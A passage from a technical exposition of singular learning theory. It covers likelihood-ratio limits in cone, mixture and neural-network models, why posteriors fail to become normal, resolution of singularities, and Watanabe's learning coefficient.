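where the maximum is over the directions with Y(ω) > 0. The limit Y is a Gaussian field, meaning a random function whose values at any finite set of directions are jointly normal. The correlation between Y(ω) and Y(ω′) is the correlation between the two derivatives s(x, ω) and s(x, ω′).

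In the special case of a regular model with d parameters, the directions fill the unit sphere in d dimensions, and Y(ω) is the component along ω of a vector Z of d independent standard normal variables. The largest component is the length of Z, so max Y² is a chi-square variable with d degrees of freedom, as in the classical theory. In a singular model, the directions may be a small part of such a sphere, or they may not fit into any finite-dimensional space.

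The estimated distance shrinks like 1/√n. Multiplied by √n, it tends to max Y, the maximum of many normal variables, which is usually not normal. Dacunha-Castelle and Gassiat point out that the direction cannot be estimated consistently. In the mixture, the estimated mean of the spurious second group is as random with a million observations as with a thousand.

Since the Fisher information along every direction is 1, the divergence at the estimate is about half the estimate's squared distance from the truth, or max Y²/(2n). The training error is minus the log likelihood ratio divided by n, or −max Y²/(2n). If rare, very bad samples do not dominate the averages, the expected gap between generalization and training error is E[max Y²]/n, compared with d/n for a regular model with d parameters.

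For the tanh unit with one standard normal input and no bias, E[max Y²] is roughly 1.4, although the unit has two parameters. Its functions range from a multiple of x, when b is very small, to a multiple of the sign of x, when b is very large. These extremes have a correlation of 0.80, so searching over b adds little to the gain from a single regular parameter.

### The cone model

To get exact values, Amari and colleagues use a model in which the set of distributions is literally a cone. With d parameters, each observation is a normal vector with d + 1 components and identity covariance, and its mean must have the form

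t · (1, cω)/√(1 + c²)

where t is any real number and ω is a vector of length one with d components. Negative values of t give the opposite half of a double cone. The constant c sets the width. If c is close to zero the cone is as thin as a needle, and if c is very large it is almost a flat d-dimensional space. The truth is the tip, t = 0.

The maximum likelihood estimate is the point m of the cone nearest to the sample mean x̄. The cone consists of straight lines through the origin, so m is the perpendicular projection of x̄ onto one of these lines, which gives m·x̄ = ‖m‖². The generalization error is ½‖m‖², and the training error is ½‖m‖² − m·x̄ = −½‖m‖². The training error is therefore the negative of the generalization error in every sample.

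Their size follows from the scaled sample mean √n x̄, which consists of d + 1 independent standard normal variables. Let z be its first component and A the length of the vector formed by the other d. The best ω points along those other components, or exactly against them if z is negative, and this gives

max Y² = (|z| + cA)²/(1 + c²)

E[max Y²] = (1 + 2c E|z| E[A] + c²d)/(1 + c²)

With ten parameters, E|z| is 0.798 and E[A] is 3.084. The expected gap is then as follows.

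| Width c | E[max Y²] | Expected gap for n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.0016 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.0048 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 0.0080 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 0.0102 |
| 5 | 10.6 | 0.0106 |
| Regular model | 10 | 0.0100 |

The AIC correction of d/n is about six times too large for the narrowest of these cones and slightly too small for the widest. As the number of parameters grows, E[max Y²] approaches c²/(1 + c²) times that number, so a cone with c = 1 behaves as if it had a little more than half its parameters.

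With c = 5, the cone's ten parameters can fit more noise than ten regular parameters do. The scaled sample mean has eleven components, and projecting it onto a flat ten-dimensional space loses 1 unit of squared length on average. The cone's surfaces lie about 11 degrees above and below such a space. A random vector in eleven dimensions typically makes an angle of about 17 degrees with the flat space, so one of the two surfaces is usually nearer to it than the flat space is. Projecting onto the cone therefore loses only 0.4 units on average.

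The equality of the two errors therefore still holds at the singularity, but it isn't enough to predict generalization loss from training loss. That also requires the value of E[max Y²], which is 8.0 at the tip of the cone with c = 1 and 10 far from the tip, where the model is regular. A statistician would have to know where the true distribution lies on the cone before choosing the correction.

In real models the shape of the cone can also depend on the true distribution. Dacunha-Castelle and Gassiat found that the limit of the likelihood ratio depends on the true mixture when a mixture model has too many groups, but not on the true process in autoregressive moving-average (ARMA) models of time series, which have similar redundancies.

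### Linear networks

A linear network is the matrix factorization model, with output BAx plus noise. *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks* (Fukumizu, 1998) uses linear networks because their MLE has an explicit formula, which tanh networks lack. The matrix BA has rank at most H, the number of hidden units. The matrices of rank at most H form a cone, because multiplying a matrix by a number does not raise its rank. The truth is a singular point if the true matrix has rank below H.

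The smallest interesting case has two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs. It has four parameters, but rescaling makes one redundant, which leaves three. When the true matrix has rank one, the gap is 3/n. When the true matrix is zero and the inputs and noise have identity covariance, the entries of the estimated matrix, multiplied by √n, would be four independent standard normal variables if there were no rank limit. The MLE replaces this matrix with the nearest matrix of rank one, whose expected squared size is 2 + π/2. The gap is therefore 3.57/n, 19 percent larger than when the true matrix has rank one.

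The discrepancy grows with the size of the network. A network with 50 inputs, 50 outputs and one hidden unit has 99 parameters after removing the surplus one. If the true matrix is zero, random matrix theory gives a gap of about 190/n, almost twice the regular value of 99/n. The gap is larger because the MLE fits the direction, out of a great many, in which the noise happens to be largest.

*Generalization Error of Linear Neural Networks in Unidentifiable Cases* (Fukumizu, 1999) gives the general result. When a smaller network could produce the target, the expected generalization error of the MLE is larger than the usual theory predicts and depends on the rank of the target.

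Fukumizu's 1998 experiments suggest that the MLE may also be a poor point at which to stop training. The generalization error of a linear network with a surplus hidden unit, averaged over 100 simulations, reached its minimum partway through gradient descent, then rose as the parameters approached the MLE. A sigmoid network with two hidden units, 100 training examples and a target of constant zero showed the same pattern, but networks without surplus units did not. Fukumizu showed that, in linear networks, the part of the fit that contains only noise is smaller midway through training than at the MLE.

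### When the likelihood ratio has no limit

The limit ½ max Y² requires the central limit theorem to hold for all directions together, not just for each one separately. Otherwise, the maximum can grow without bound. In the best-known example, from Hartigan (1985), the model is the mixture (1 − a)ψ(x) + aψ(x − μ), the true distribution is N(0, 1), and μ is unrestricted.

In this model the correlation between the directions μ and ν is

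(exp(μν) − 1) / √[(exp(μ²) − 1)(exp(ν²) − 1)]

The correlation is 0.67 for means of 1 and 2 but only 0.014 for means of 1 and 4. For any two of the means 4, 8, 12 and so on, it is below 0.0004, so we can choose as many nearly independent directions as we like. The largest of m independent standard normal variables is about √(2 log m), and half its square is about log m. Since m can be arbitrarily large, the likelihood ratio exceeds any fixed number with probability approaching one.

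But only some of these directions are useful at a given sample size. Shi and Drton (2024), in *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models*, review the work that followed Hartigan's result. With n observations, the normal approximation holds only for means up to about √(½ log n), because samples of that size contain too few points farther out. The number of nearly independent directions in this range is proportional to √(log n), so the likelihood ratio grows like ½ log log n.

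Hartigan conjectured that the log-likelihood ratio grows at the order log log n. Peter Bickel and Herman Chernoff proved in 1993 that its quadratic approximation grows at this rate, and Xin Liu and Yongzhao Shao proved in 2004 that the log-likelihood ratio does too. Twice the log-likelihood ratio, minus log log n and plus log(2π²), tends to an extreme-value distribution, a type of limit that describes maxima.

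This growth is extremely slow, since log log n is 1.9 for a thousand observations and 2.6 for a million. The limiting distribution is also a poor guide at ordinary sample sizes. For n = 1,000 it gives twice the likelihood ratio a mean of about 0.1, but setting a = 1 and μ = x̄ already gives a mean of 1. Shi and Drton mention simulations from 1988 of a mixture with two unknown means and a common unknown variance. For fewer than 1,000 observations, twice the likelihood ratio approximately followed a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. In mixtures like these, the divergence has little effect on a typical data set, although it is a serious problem for the theory.

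The failure is much worse if the two groups can have different variances. Centring one group on a single observation and letting its variance shrink to zero makes the likelihood grow without bound, so the likelihood has no global maximum. Shi and Drton credit this 1956 observation to Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz.

### Redundant units in tanh networks

Fukumizu turned Hartigan's argument into a general condition in the 2003 paper on unidentifiable models. The likelihood ratio diverges if the derivatives s(x, ω), which all have variance one, tend to zero in probability along some sequence of directions. Because their variance stays at one, the derivatives in such a sequence are very large for a few rare values of the data and close to zero for almost all others. Two functions that are large on different rare events are almost uncorrelated, so the sequence contains arbitrarily many nearly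 independent directions. In the mixture, this happens as μ goes to infinity.

A tanh unit with a bias satisfies the condition. With very large incoming weights it becomes a step, and the bias can place the step so far out that only a small fraction of the inputs lies beyond it. Fukumizu proved that the likelihood ratio diverges whenever the network has more hidden units than the true function needs. A unit with one input and no bias always has its step at zero, which is why the single tanh unit gave a finite value, 1.4.

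How fast the ratio diverges depends on the number of redundant units. For a single step unit with true function zero, Fukumizu cites a 1996 result by Hayasaka and colleagues that the ratio is of order log log n. The noise beyond the step is a sum over the inputs there. Sums over k and k′ inputs, with k smaller than k′, have correlation √(k/k′), which is ¼ when k′ = 16k. The number of nearly independent step positions in a sample of size n is therefore proportional to log n, and its logarithm is about log log n.

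With two redundant units, two steep steps in opposite directions can form a bump over any interval. Bumps over separate intervals are uncorrelated, so the number of nearly independent directions can grow like a power of n. Fukumizu divides part of the input range into n^γ intervals, for a small γ, and proves that the likelihood ratio is at least of order log n. Hagiwara and colleagues had already found this order for least squares, but Fukumizu's proof also covers other kinds of noise and networks with binary outputs.

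For normal noise with variance one, a simpler argument also gives the order log n. The two redundant units can form a very narrow bump at one training input, with height equal to the noise there. The network then fits that observation exactly, and the log likelihood rises by half the squared noise. The largest squared noise among n observations is about 2 log n, so placing the bump there gains about log n. With 1,000 observations, the expected gain is about 6. The two units have six parameters, which would gain 3 on average in a regular model.

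The effect of the bump on new data depends on its width. If it extends halfway to the neighbouring inputs, it covers about 1/n of the input distribution and increases the generalization error by about as much as it decreases the training error. A much narrower bump gives the same training loss but hardly affects new data. When the weights are unbounded, the two errors may therefore not even be equal up to sign, because the training data do not determine the fitted function between the observed inputs.

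### Bounded parameters

A natural objection to these results is that nobody uses infinite weights. Rynkiewicz (2010), in *Asymptotic law of likelihood ratio for multilayer perceptron models*, notes that computers work only with bounded numbers and that limiting the parameters is good numerical practice. The paper considers networks with one hidden layer and normal noise, and requires all parameters to stay below some large constant. Twice the likelihood ratio then has a finite limit, the maximum of a squared Gaussian field, even if the network has too many hidden units.

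Rynkiewicz's result answers the divergence results, but besides an upper bound, it requires the incoming and outgoing weights of every hidden unit to stay a fixed distance from zero. A surplus unit therefore cannot be inactive and has to duplicate one of the units in the true network. This removes one of the two main sources of singularity, the free incoming weights of a unit that contributes nothing. The directions that remain depend on the true network, so the limit is finite but its value is still unknown.

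A finite limit still helps find the right number of hidden units. If the penalty for each extra unit grows without bound, but more slowly than n, it eventually exceeds any improvement in fit that comes from surplus units fitting noise. Rynkiewicz proves that such a penalty selects the true number with probability approaching one. One example is the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty of ½ log n per parameter. The result doesn't give the gap between training error and generalization error.

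For mixtures, Dacunha-Castelle and Gassiat proved in 1999 that the likelihood ratio has a finite limit if the parameters of the groups are bounded and the densities are sufficiently smooth. They dropped the earlier assumption that the groups stay a fixed distance apart. When two groups merge, their first-order effects can cancel, and the directions then include second derivatives of the density. If the true distribution is standard normal, one such direction is (x² − 1)/√2, which describes a small increase in variance.

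Bounding the parameters does not always keep the likelihood ratio from diverging. Dacunha-Castelle and Gassiat cite Gabriela Ciuperca's result that the ratio goes to infinity with probability ½ for mixtures of shifted exponential distributions. Rynkiewicz mentions that it can also diverge in hidden Markov models with bounded parameters.

*On a surprising behavior of the likelihood ratio test in non-parametric mixture models* (2025) studies mixtures with bounded group parameters and any number of groups, including a continuous range of them. The test compares one fixed mixture with all the others. For normal distributions with different means and for Poisson distributions, the likelihood ratio stays bounded in probability if and only if the true mixture has finitely many groups. This is surprising because the set of alternatives is the same whether the true mixture has finitely or infinitely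 many groups.

The conic description also assumes that the model is regular along each direction, which can fail. *Non-Standard Boundary Behaviour in Two-Component Mixture Models*, by Battey, McCullagh and Xiang, studies a mixture of the standard normal distribution and a completely known distribution with heavier tails. Only the share of the second distribution is unknown, and its true value is zero. Because a share cannot be negative, the classical theory for parameters at a boundary predicts a positive estimate in half of all samples. But with heavy tails the Fisher information at zero is infinite, and the probability of a positive estimate tends to zero. If the second distribution has Cauchy tails, that probability is approximately 1/(2 log n), or about 7 percent for n = 1,000. The likelihood ratio then tends to zero instead of infinity. Among samples with a positive estimate, twice the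 ratio has a limiting distribution close, but not equal, to a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom.

### Tests that avoid the chi-square limit

Recent methods for choosing the number of groups in a mixture deal with the lack of a chi-square limit in different ways. *Estimating the Number of Components in Panel Data Finite Mixture Regression Models* (2025) studies repeated observations of the same units, such as firms. For the case in which one of two groups has share zero, it keeps the groups' parameters a minimum distance apart, which excludes merging groups. It then follows the direction-by-direction approach, deriving the limit of the likelihood ratio separately for each possible difference between the parameters. *Confidence set for mixture order selection* (2025) adds a penalty to the likelihood ratio and reports a set of plausible numbers of groups instead of a single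 number.

A more radical solution is to fit the larger model on one part of the data and compute the likelihood ratio on the rest. Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan proposed this method in 2020 and called it universal inference. The test statistic is the likelihood of the held-out data under the fitted larger model, divided by the maximum likelihood of the smaller model on the same data. If the smaller model is true, the expected value of this ratio is at most 1, so the ratio exceeds 20 with probability at most 5 percent. This holds for every sample size and does not require a regular model, a Gaussian field or bounds on the parameters.

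Shi and Drton found that in Hartigan's mixture, when the truth is N(0, 1) and half of the data are used for fitting, twice the logarithm of the quotient is approximately normal with mean −log log n and standard deviation 2√(log log n). On the half used for fitting, twice the log-likelihood ratio is about log log n. The loss on new data therefore equals the gain on the training data to leading order. Measured as errors, both have size (log log n)/(2n₁), where n₁ is the number of observations used for fitting, so they grow without bound relative to 1/n.

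Shi and Drton proved that this test can detect departures of order √((log log n)/n) from a single normal distribution, the same rate as the ordinary likelihood ratio test, even though it gives up half the data and makes few assumptions. Some earlier simulations had found the test very conservative, which suggested that it would miss many real second groups.

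## Why the posterior does not become normal

The maximum likelihood estimator uses the single direction that fits the sample best, while Bayesian estimation averages over parameters. Bayesian predictions therefore depend on how the posterior spreads over all the parameters that fit about equally well. For large n, this spread has a simple form in a regular model but usually a different form in a singular one. Finding the form for singular models required a theorem from algebraic geometry.

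### The normal approximation

The Bernstein-von Mises theorem justifies approximating the posterior of a regular model by the normal distribution N(ŵ, I⁻¹/n). The approximation holds in total variation, which means that the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any set of parameters tends to zero. The prior does not affect the limit, provided that its density is continuous and positive at the true parameter. *Semiparametric posterior limits* (2013) suggests, based on a simulated example, that the limit becomes a good approximation at several hundred to several thousand observations. Its version of the theorem assumes that the Fisher matrix is invertible.

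The Laplace approximation applies the same idea to the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior:

Zₙ = ∫ φ(w) p(x₁|w) ⋯ p(xₙ|w) dw

This is the constant that makes the posterior integrate to one, and Bayesian statisticians also use it to compare models. *Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020) outlines the usual derivation. One restricts the integral to a neighbourhood of ŵ, replaces the log likelihood by its second-order Taylor expansion, and evaluates the Gaussian integral that remains. The result is

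Zₙ ≈ (maximized likelihood) × φ(ŵ) × (2π/n)^(d/2) / √det ∇²Lₙ(ŵ)

For the coin that came up heads 60 times in 100 flips, with a uniform prior, the exact marginal likelihood is 0.1219 times the maximized likelihood, and the approximation gives 0.1228.

The Gaussian integral is the step that needs an invertible matrix, because it is finite only if the quadratic function in the exponent decreases in every direction. If the function is flat in one direction, the determinant is zero and the formula gives an infinite marginal likelihood. The theorem also fails in this case, because its covariance matrix contains I⁻¹, which does not exist.

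### A posterior along a cross

Take the product model N(ab, 1) with true mean zero and a prior that is uniform on the square where a and b both lie between −1 and 1. Let z = √n x̄, which is a standard normal variable. The log likelihood of (a, b), minus that of the true distribution, is

√n z ab − ½ n a²b²

The posterior density is proportional to the exponential of this expression. It is high in a thin band around the two axes, where |ab| is at most a few times 1/√n. *Illustrating Watanabe's Singular Learning Theory with a Gaussian Mixture Model* shows the same pattern in a posterior for a two-parameter mixture, computed on a grid from 100 observations.

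We integrate over b to find the posterior of a alone. If |a| is much larger than 1/√n, the values of b that fit lie in an interval whose width is proportional to 1/(√n |a|), so the density of a is proportional to 1/|a|. If |a| is much smaller than 1/√n, every b in the square fits and the density is flat. Because a density proportional to 1/|a| is uniform in log|a|, the posterior of log|a| is, to leading order, uniform between −½ log n and 0. The median of |a| is then n^(−1/4) to leading order, or 0.1 for n = 10,000. At the same n, a regular parameter with Fisher information 1 would have a posterior standard deviation of 0.01.

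At n = 10,000, the exact median of |a| is 0.073 if the sample mean is exactly zero and 0.13 if it is two standard errors from zero. In the first case, |a| is above 0.1 with probability 44 percent and below 0.01 with probability 14 percent. Reducing the median to about 0.01 would take a hundred million observations. The standard deviation of a shrinks even more slowly, from 0.31 at ten thousand observations to 0.26 at a million. The posterior eventually concentrates at the origin, where the axes cross, but the probability outside any fixed neighbourhood of the origin falls only like 1/log n.

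The posterior of the product ab behaves very differently. Under this prior the product has density −½ log|ab|, which is infinite at zero but only logarithmically so. The posterior of √n ab is therefore proportional to

(½ log n − log|t|) exp(−½(t − z)²), where t = √n ab

As n grows, the first factor becomes practically constant, and the posterior of ab approaches N(x̄, 1/n), which is the usual normal limit and rate. With n = 10,000 and a sample mean of zero, the posterior standard deviation of ab is 0.009. Since predictions depend only on ab, they can be accurate while a and b remain very uncertain.

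The likelihood depends only on the product ab, so the distribution of a given ab is the same in the posterior as in the prior. *On the Bayesian analysis of a non-identifiable binomial model* (2026) studies a binomial distribution whose success probability is a product p₁p₂. If the observed success rate tends to a number α between 0 and 1, the posterior concentrates on the curve p₁p₂ = α, and the posterior variance of each factor tends to a positive constant. With uniform priors and α = ¼, the posterior of p₁ tends to a distribution on the interval from ¼ to 1 with mean 0.54 and standard deviation 0.21.

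The influence of the prior therefore need not disappear. *Consistency and efficiency of Bayesian estimators in generalised linear inverse problems* (2011) extends the Bernstein-von Mises theorem to some nonidentifiable problems and finds that the posterior's limit and rate of convergence then both depend on the prior. This dependence is awkward if the prior is meant to state a belief. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, observes that the individual parameters of such a model have no concrete meaning, so knowledge about the data cannot determine a prior for them. Watanabe recommends treating the prior as part of the model and judging it by the resulting predictions.

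### What the Laplace approximation gets wrong

In the product model, the matrix of second derivatives has determinant zero at every maximum likelihood estimate, so the Laplace formula gives an infinite marginal likelihood. The true value is finite and shrinks like (log n)/√n, compared with 1/n in a regular model with two parameters. With n = 10,000 and a sample mean of zero, the marginal likelihood is 0.066 times the likelihood of the true distribution. For a regular model with the same prior and an identity Fisher matrix, the ratio would be 0.00016.

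A common way to avoid the zero determinant is to expand the log posterior instead of the log likelihood, because a normal prior adds curvature in every direction. Suppose a and b have independent standard normal priors and the sample mean is zero. The posterior then peaks at the origin, where the log likelihood has no quadratic term. All the curvature there comes from the prior, so the normal approximation equals the prior for any number of observations n. Under this approximation, the standard deviation of the product ab is 1, whereas under the true posterior it is about 1/√n.

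The normal approximation can still work if the flat directions are straight. *On the Convergence of the Laplace Approximation* (2019) gives an example in which the predictions depend only on x₂ − x₁, the difference between two parameters. The best-fitting parameters form a straight line, and the approximation converges to the posterior. In another example, the approximation concentrates on a straight set, but the best-fitting parameters do not form that set, and the approximation does not converge to the posterior.

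*Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) calls the Laplace approximation "egregiously inappropriate" for neural networks. It also reports that the method is becoming more popular in Bayesian deep learning, perhaps because people believe there is no practical alternative. The product model supports the criticism for the marginal likelihood and the shape of the posterior. A normal approximation may still usefully describe the neighbourhood of one trained network, but the theorem does not justify it there.

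### Coordinates that turn the divergence into a product

The product model is unusually easy because its divergence, ½a²b², is already a product of even powers, so one can integrate over one coordinate at a time. A sum such as a² + b⁴ does not factor in this way.

Suppose the data are two-dimensional and normal, with identity covariance matrix and mean (a, b²). If the true mean is (0, 0), the divergence is K = ½(a² + b⁴). The divergence of a normal mixture has the same form where its two groups merge.

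The remedy is a change of coordinates called a blow-up. It resembles polar coordinates, which turn a² + b² into r² and replace the origin with a circle of directions, but it uses slopes instead of angles. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes a blow-up as replacing the singular point with a larger geometric object that records the directions in which the pieces of the true set meet there.

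Substituting a = bv gives K = ½b²(v² + b²). The factor b² has come out, but the bracket is still a sum of two terms that vanish together. A second blow-up, v = bs, gives

K = ½ b⁴ (1 + s²), with a = b²s

The factor 1 + s² is never zero, so a further smooth change of coordinates can absorb it, leaving a pure power of one coordinate. The substitution also rescales areas. A small rectangle with sides db and ds corresponds to an area of b² db ds in the original parameters, so the prior gains a factor of b². These coordinates miss some parameters, such as those with b = 0 and a ≠ 0, but other coordinate patches cover them in the same way.

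Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a finite number of such steps is always enough. For any analytic function K(w) ≥ 0 on a bounded parameter set, there is a map w = g(u) from a new space such that, in each of finitely many patches,

K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d)

φ(g(u)) |g′(u)| = b(u) |u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|

Here |g′(u)| is the factor by which the map stretches volumes, b(u) is a positive function, and the exponents are nonnegative integers. An analytic function is one that equals its Taylor series near every point. The theorem is called resolution of singularities. The map is one-to-one away from the true parameters, so the new coordinates describe the same model. *Asymptotic Model Selection for Naive Bayesian Networks* (2013) points out that these coordinates reduce the integral behind the marginal likelihood to integrals over single variables. The exponents determine the learning coefficient,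 which replaces half the parameter count in Bayesian estimation.

The blow-up keeps d coordinates and makes the true set simpler by spreading it out. Watanabe also considers the opposite approach, merging all parameters that give the same distribution, but rejects it because the neighbourhood of a merged singular point generally has infinite dimension.

### The standard form and the limiting posterior

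Simplifying K is only half the problem, because the posterior depends on the training data as well as on the divergence. Watanabe writes the training error as

Kₙ(w) = K(w) − √(K(w)/n) ξₙ(w)

where ξₙ(w) is the random part, scaled so that its variance stays bounded as w approaches a true parameter. At a true parameter it is zero divided by zero. In the model with mean (a, b²), let z₁ and z₂ be √n times the two sample means. Then

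ξₙ = √2 (a z₁ + b² z₂) / √(a² + b⁴)

This expression has no single value at the origin, because its limit depends on the path. Along the curve a = sb² it equals √2 (s z₁ + z₂)/√(1 + s²), which depends on s. The blow-up uses s as one of its new coordinates and replaces the point a = b = 0 with a line along which s varies, so ξₙ has a definite value at each point of the line.

Hironaka's theorem makes this possible in general. In the new coordinates one can divide the log density by the square root of K without trouble, and the training loss takes what Watanabe calls its standard form:

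Lₙ(g(u)) = Lₙ(w₀) + u²ᵏ − (1/√n) uᵏ ξₙ(u)

where uᵏ is short for u₁^(k₁) ⋯ u_d^(k_d). As n grows, ξₙ(u) tends to a Gaussian process ξ(u), which on the true set is, apart from a factor of √2, the same kind of Gaussian field that determines the likelihood ratio. Watanabe describes its covariance as a generalized Fisher information matrix, and nothing in the argument requires inverting it.

The posterior then has a limit if one measures it on the right scale. Let t = nK(w), the divergence multiplied by the sample size. At each point u of the true set that keeps its weight as n grows, the limiting density of t is proportional to

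t^(λ−1) exp(−t + √t ξ(u))

where λ is the learning coefficient. The divergence of parameters drawn from the posterior is thus of order 1/n, as in a regular model, even when the parameters themselves converge much more slowly.

In the model with mean (a, b²), one can see directly that the limit is not normal. With α = √n a and β = n^(1/4) b, and any prior that is continuous and positive at the origin, the limiting posterior density is proportional to

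exp(−½(α − z₁)² − ½(β² − z₂)²)

The first parameter has a normal posterior with standard deviation 1/√n. The posterior of the second is wider, on the scale n^(−1/4), and its shape depends on the sample. If z₂ = 2 and n = 10,000, there are two peaks, near b = −0.14 and b = 0.14, and the density at b = 0 is 14 percent of its value at the peaks. If z₂ = −2, there is one peak at zero. *Regular and Singular Models* emphasizes that the posterior in a regular model approaches a normal distribution whatever the sample, and only its centre varies.

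### What the theory assumes

*From Global to Local* (2025) lists the current technical conditions. Most importantly, the log density must be an analytic function of the parameters, and the parameter set must be compact (closed and bounded). The set's boundary must be described by finitely many analytic inequalities, and the prior must be an analytic function times a smooth positive one. If several parameters minimize the expected loss, they must all give the same distribution. Finally, the variance of the log density ratio must be at most a constant times its mean. According to Watanabe's 2022 review, this last condition holds whenever the truth is realizable.

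Watanabe gives an example in which the maximum likelihood estimator does not exist because the parameter set is unbounded. The model is a regression curve a·sin(bx), and the true function is zero. A sine wave with a high enough frequency can pass as close as one likes to any finite number of data points, provided that the inputs have no exact arithmetic relation to one another. The likelihood therefore approaches the value for a perfect fit but almost never reaches it. This cannot happen if b is bounded.

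The condition on the prior also matters. Watanabe's counterexample is a prior proportional to exp(−1/‖w‖²) near a true parameter at the origin. This function is smooth but not analytic, because all its derivatives are zero at the origin even though it is positive everywhere else nearby. Even in the regular model N(w, 1), this prior pushes the posterior about (2/n)^(1/4) away from the true parameter, which is 0.12 for n = 10,000. The resulting divergence is about 0.007, more than a hundred times the classical 1/(2n), and it shrinks like 1/√n instead of 1/n.

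Some standard examples of singular models do not meet the analytic condition. Yamazaki (2012), in *Asymptotic Accuracy of Bayes Estimation for Latent Variables with Redundancy*, considers the mixture of N(0, 1) and N(2, 1) in which only the share a of the second group is unknown. If the true share is zero, the divergence has no convergent Taylor series at a = 0, because the coefficient of aʲ grows roughly like exp(2j²). ReLU networks violate the condition because a ReLU has a kink at zero. The theory can still cover such models, but this takes arguments beyond the general theorem. Watanabe shows that the same theory applies if the divergence is an analytic function multiplied by a positive one, and researchers have worked out learning coefficients for normal mixtures and some ReLU networks.

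### Parameters and hidden labels

In a mixture model, the parameters are often less interesting than the hidden labels that assign each observation to a group. The posterior over the labels can behave differently from the one over the parameters. Yamazaki studies a mixture with two groups when the true distribution has only one. Each observation is the number of successes in at least three trials. The prior density of a, the share of one group, is proportional to (a(1 − a))^(η−1). Setting η = 1 gives a uniform prior, and a smaller η favours shares near 0 or 1.

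The true parameters form the same three lines as in the normal mixture. The posterior converges to the lines with an empty group if η is below ½, and to the line with two identical groups if η is above ½. With a uniform prior, Yamazaki's exponents imply that the posterior probability near the empty-group lines, away from where they meet the third line, falls slowly, at the rate n^(−1/4).

The labels show no such change, because the most probable labelling puts all observations in one group for every value of η. On the line where the groups are identical, a share of ½ gives each labelling a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, while a share near 1 gives the one-group labelling a probability near 1. The error per observation in the estimated distribution of the labels also shrinks more slowly than the error in predicting new data, at the rate (log n)/n instead of 1/n. *Bayesian Estimation of Multidimensional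 Latent Variables and Its Asymptotic Accuracy* (Yamazaki, 2015) extends the analysis to models with too many hidden variables. Summing over the redundant variables, instead of holding them constant, never increases the error and can reduce it.

This affects label probabilities calculated from sampled parameters. Suppose η = 1 and we average the probability of the one-group labelling over draws from the posterior. Most draws have a share well inside the interval from 0 to 1, and with 100 observations a share of ½ contributes only about 10⁻³⁰. Almost all the true probability comes from rare draws with a share near 0 or 1, so a sample of ordinary size can give far too small an answer.

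Yamazaki also argues that Gibbs sampling can fail in the opposite direction. This method alternates between drawing labels given the parameters and drawing parameters given the labels. In theory, the parameter draws follow the correct posterior. In practice, Yamazaki expects them to stay near the empty-group lines, where the joint density of labels and parameters is highest, and cites a normal mixture experiment in which they did.

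The location of the peak alone does not establish this. With a uniform prior, the exponents in Yamazaki's theory give the one-group labelling a posterior probability of order n^(−3/4), which tends to zero even though no other labelling is more probable. Each labelling that uses both groups is much less probable, but there are vastly more of them, so a sampler that runs long enough will spend most of its time among them. Slow movement is a more plausible cause of the failure. When the groups are identical and have equal shares, one round of Gibbs sampling changes the share by only about 0.7/√n. With 10,000 observations, the sampler needs thousands of rounds to move from equal shares to an empty group or back, and a shorter run will mostly reflect where it started.

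## The learning coefficient in place of the parameter count

In both regular and singular models, the posterior favours parameters whose divergence K(w) is of order 1/n. The two kinds of model differ in how much prior probability these parameters have. The learning coefficient λ and its multiplicity m measure this amount, and λ replaces half the parameter count in the formula for the Bayesian generalization error.

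### Prior mass near the truth

Let V(ε) be the prior probability that K(w) is below ε. As ε tends to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. In a regular model with d parameters, the region where K(w) < ε is an ellipsoid whose axes are proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. For any model, 2λ is therefore an effective number of parameters, though not necessarily a whole number.

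In the model N(w³, 1) with true mean zero, the divergence ½w⁶ is below ε when |w| < (2ε)^(1/6). Under a uniform prior on the interval from −1 to 1, this region has prior mass V(ε) = (2ε)^(1/6), so λ = 1/6 and m = 1. For ε = 0.0001, the region holds 24 percent of the prior mass, while the corresponding region in the regular model N(w, 1) holds 1.4 percent.

For the product model N(ab, 1) with true mean zero and a uniform prior on the square, the region is |ab| < √(2ε), a thin band around both axes. Integrating its width gives

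V(ε) = √(2ε) (1 + ½ log(1/(2ε)))

so λ = ½ and m = 2. The logarithm comes from the crossing at the origin, where the band becomes wide. If the true mean were ½, the band would follow a smooth hyperbola, and λ would still be ½ but m would be 1.

### The zeta function

The second definition uses an integral that depends on a complex number z:

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw

Watanabe calls this the zeta function of the model. When z is negative, K(w)^z is very large near the true parameters, and the integral diverges once z is negative enough. The more prior mass lies near the truth, the sooner this happens. If V(ε) were exactly ε^λ for ε between 0 and 1, the integral would be

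∫₀¹ ε^z λ ε^(λ−1) dε = λ/(z + λ)

which is infinite at z = −λ. Such a point is called a pole. In general, Watanabe defines −λ as the largest pole of the zeta function and m as its order, meaning the power to which 1/(z + λ) appears there. All the poles are negative rational numbers. The two examples give

- ζ(z) = 2^(−z)/(6z + 1) for N(w³, 1), with a simple pole at −1/6
- ζ(z) = 2^(−z)/(2z + 1)² for the product model, with a double pole at −½

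In the coordinates that Hironaka's theorem provides, each u_j contributes a pole of the zeta function at −(h_j + 1)/(2k_j), where 2k_j is its exponent in the divergence and h_j its exponent in the rescaled prior. So λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates that attain it in a single patch. For the model with mean (a, b²), the two blow-ups gave b⁴ in the divergence and b² in the prior, so λ = (2 + 1)/4 = ¾.

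One can often find the learning coefficient without blow-ups. Watanabe lists two rules for a divergence K built from two parts that depend on separate groups of parameters with independent priors. The learning coefficient of K is the sum of the parts' coefficients if K is their sum, and the smaller of the two if K is their product. For K = a² + b⁴, the sum rule gives ½ + ¼ = ¾.

### What λ controls

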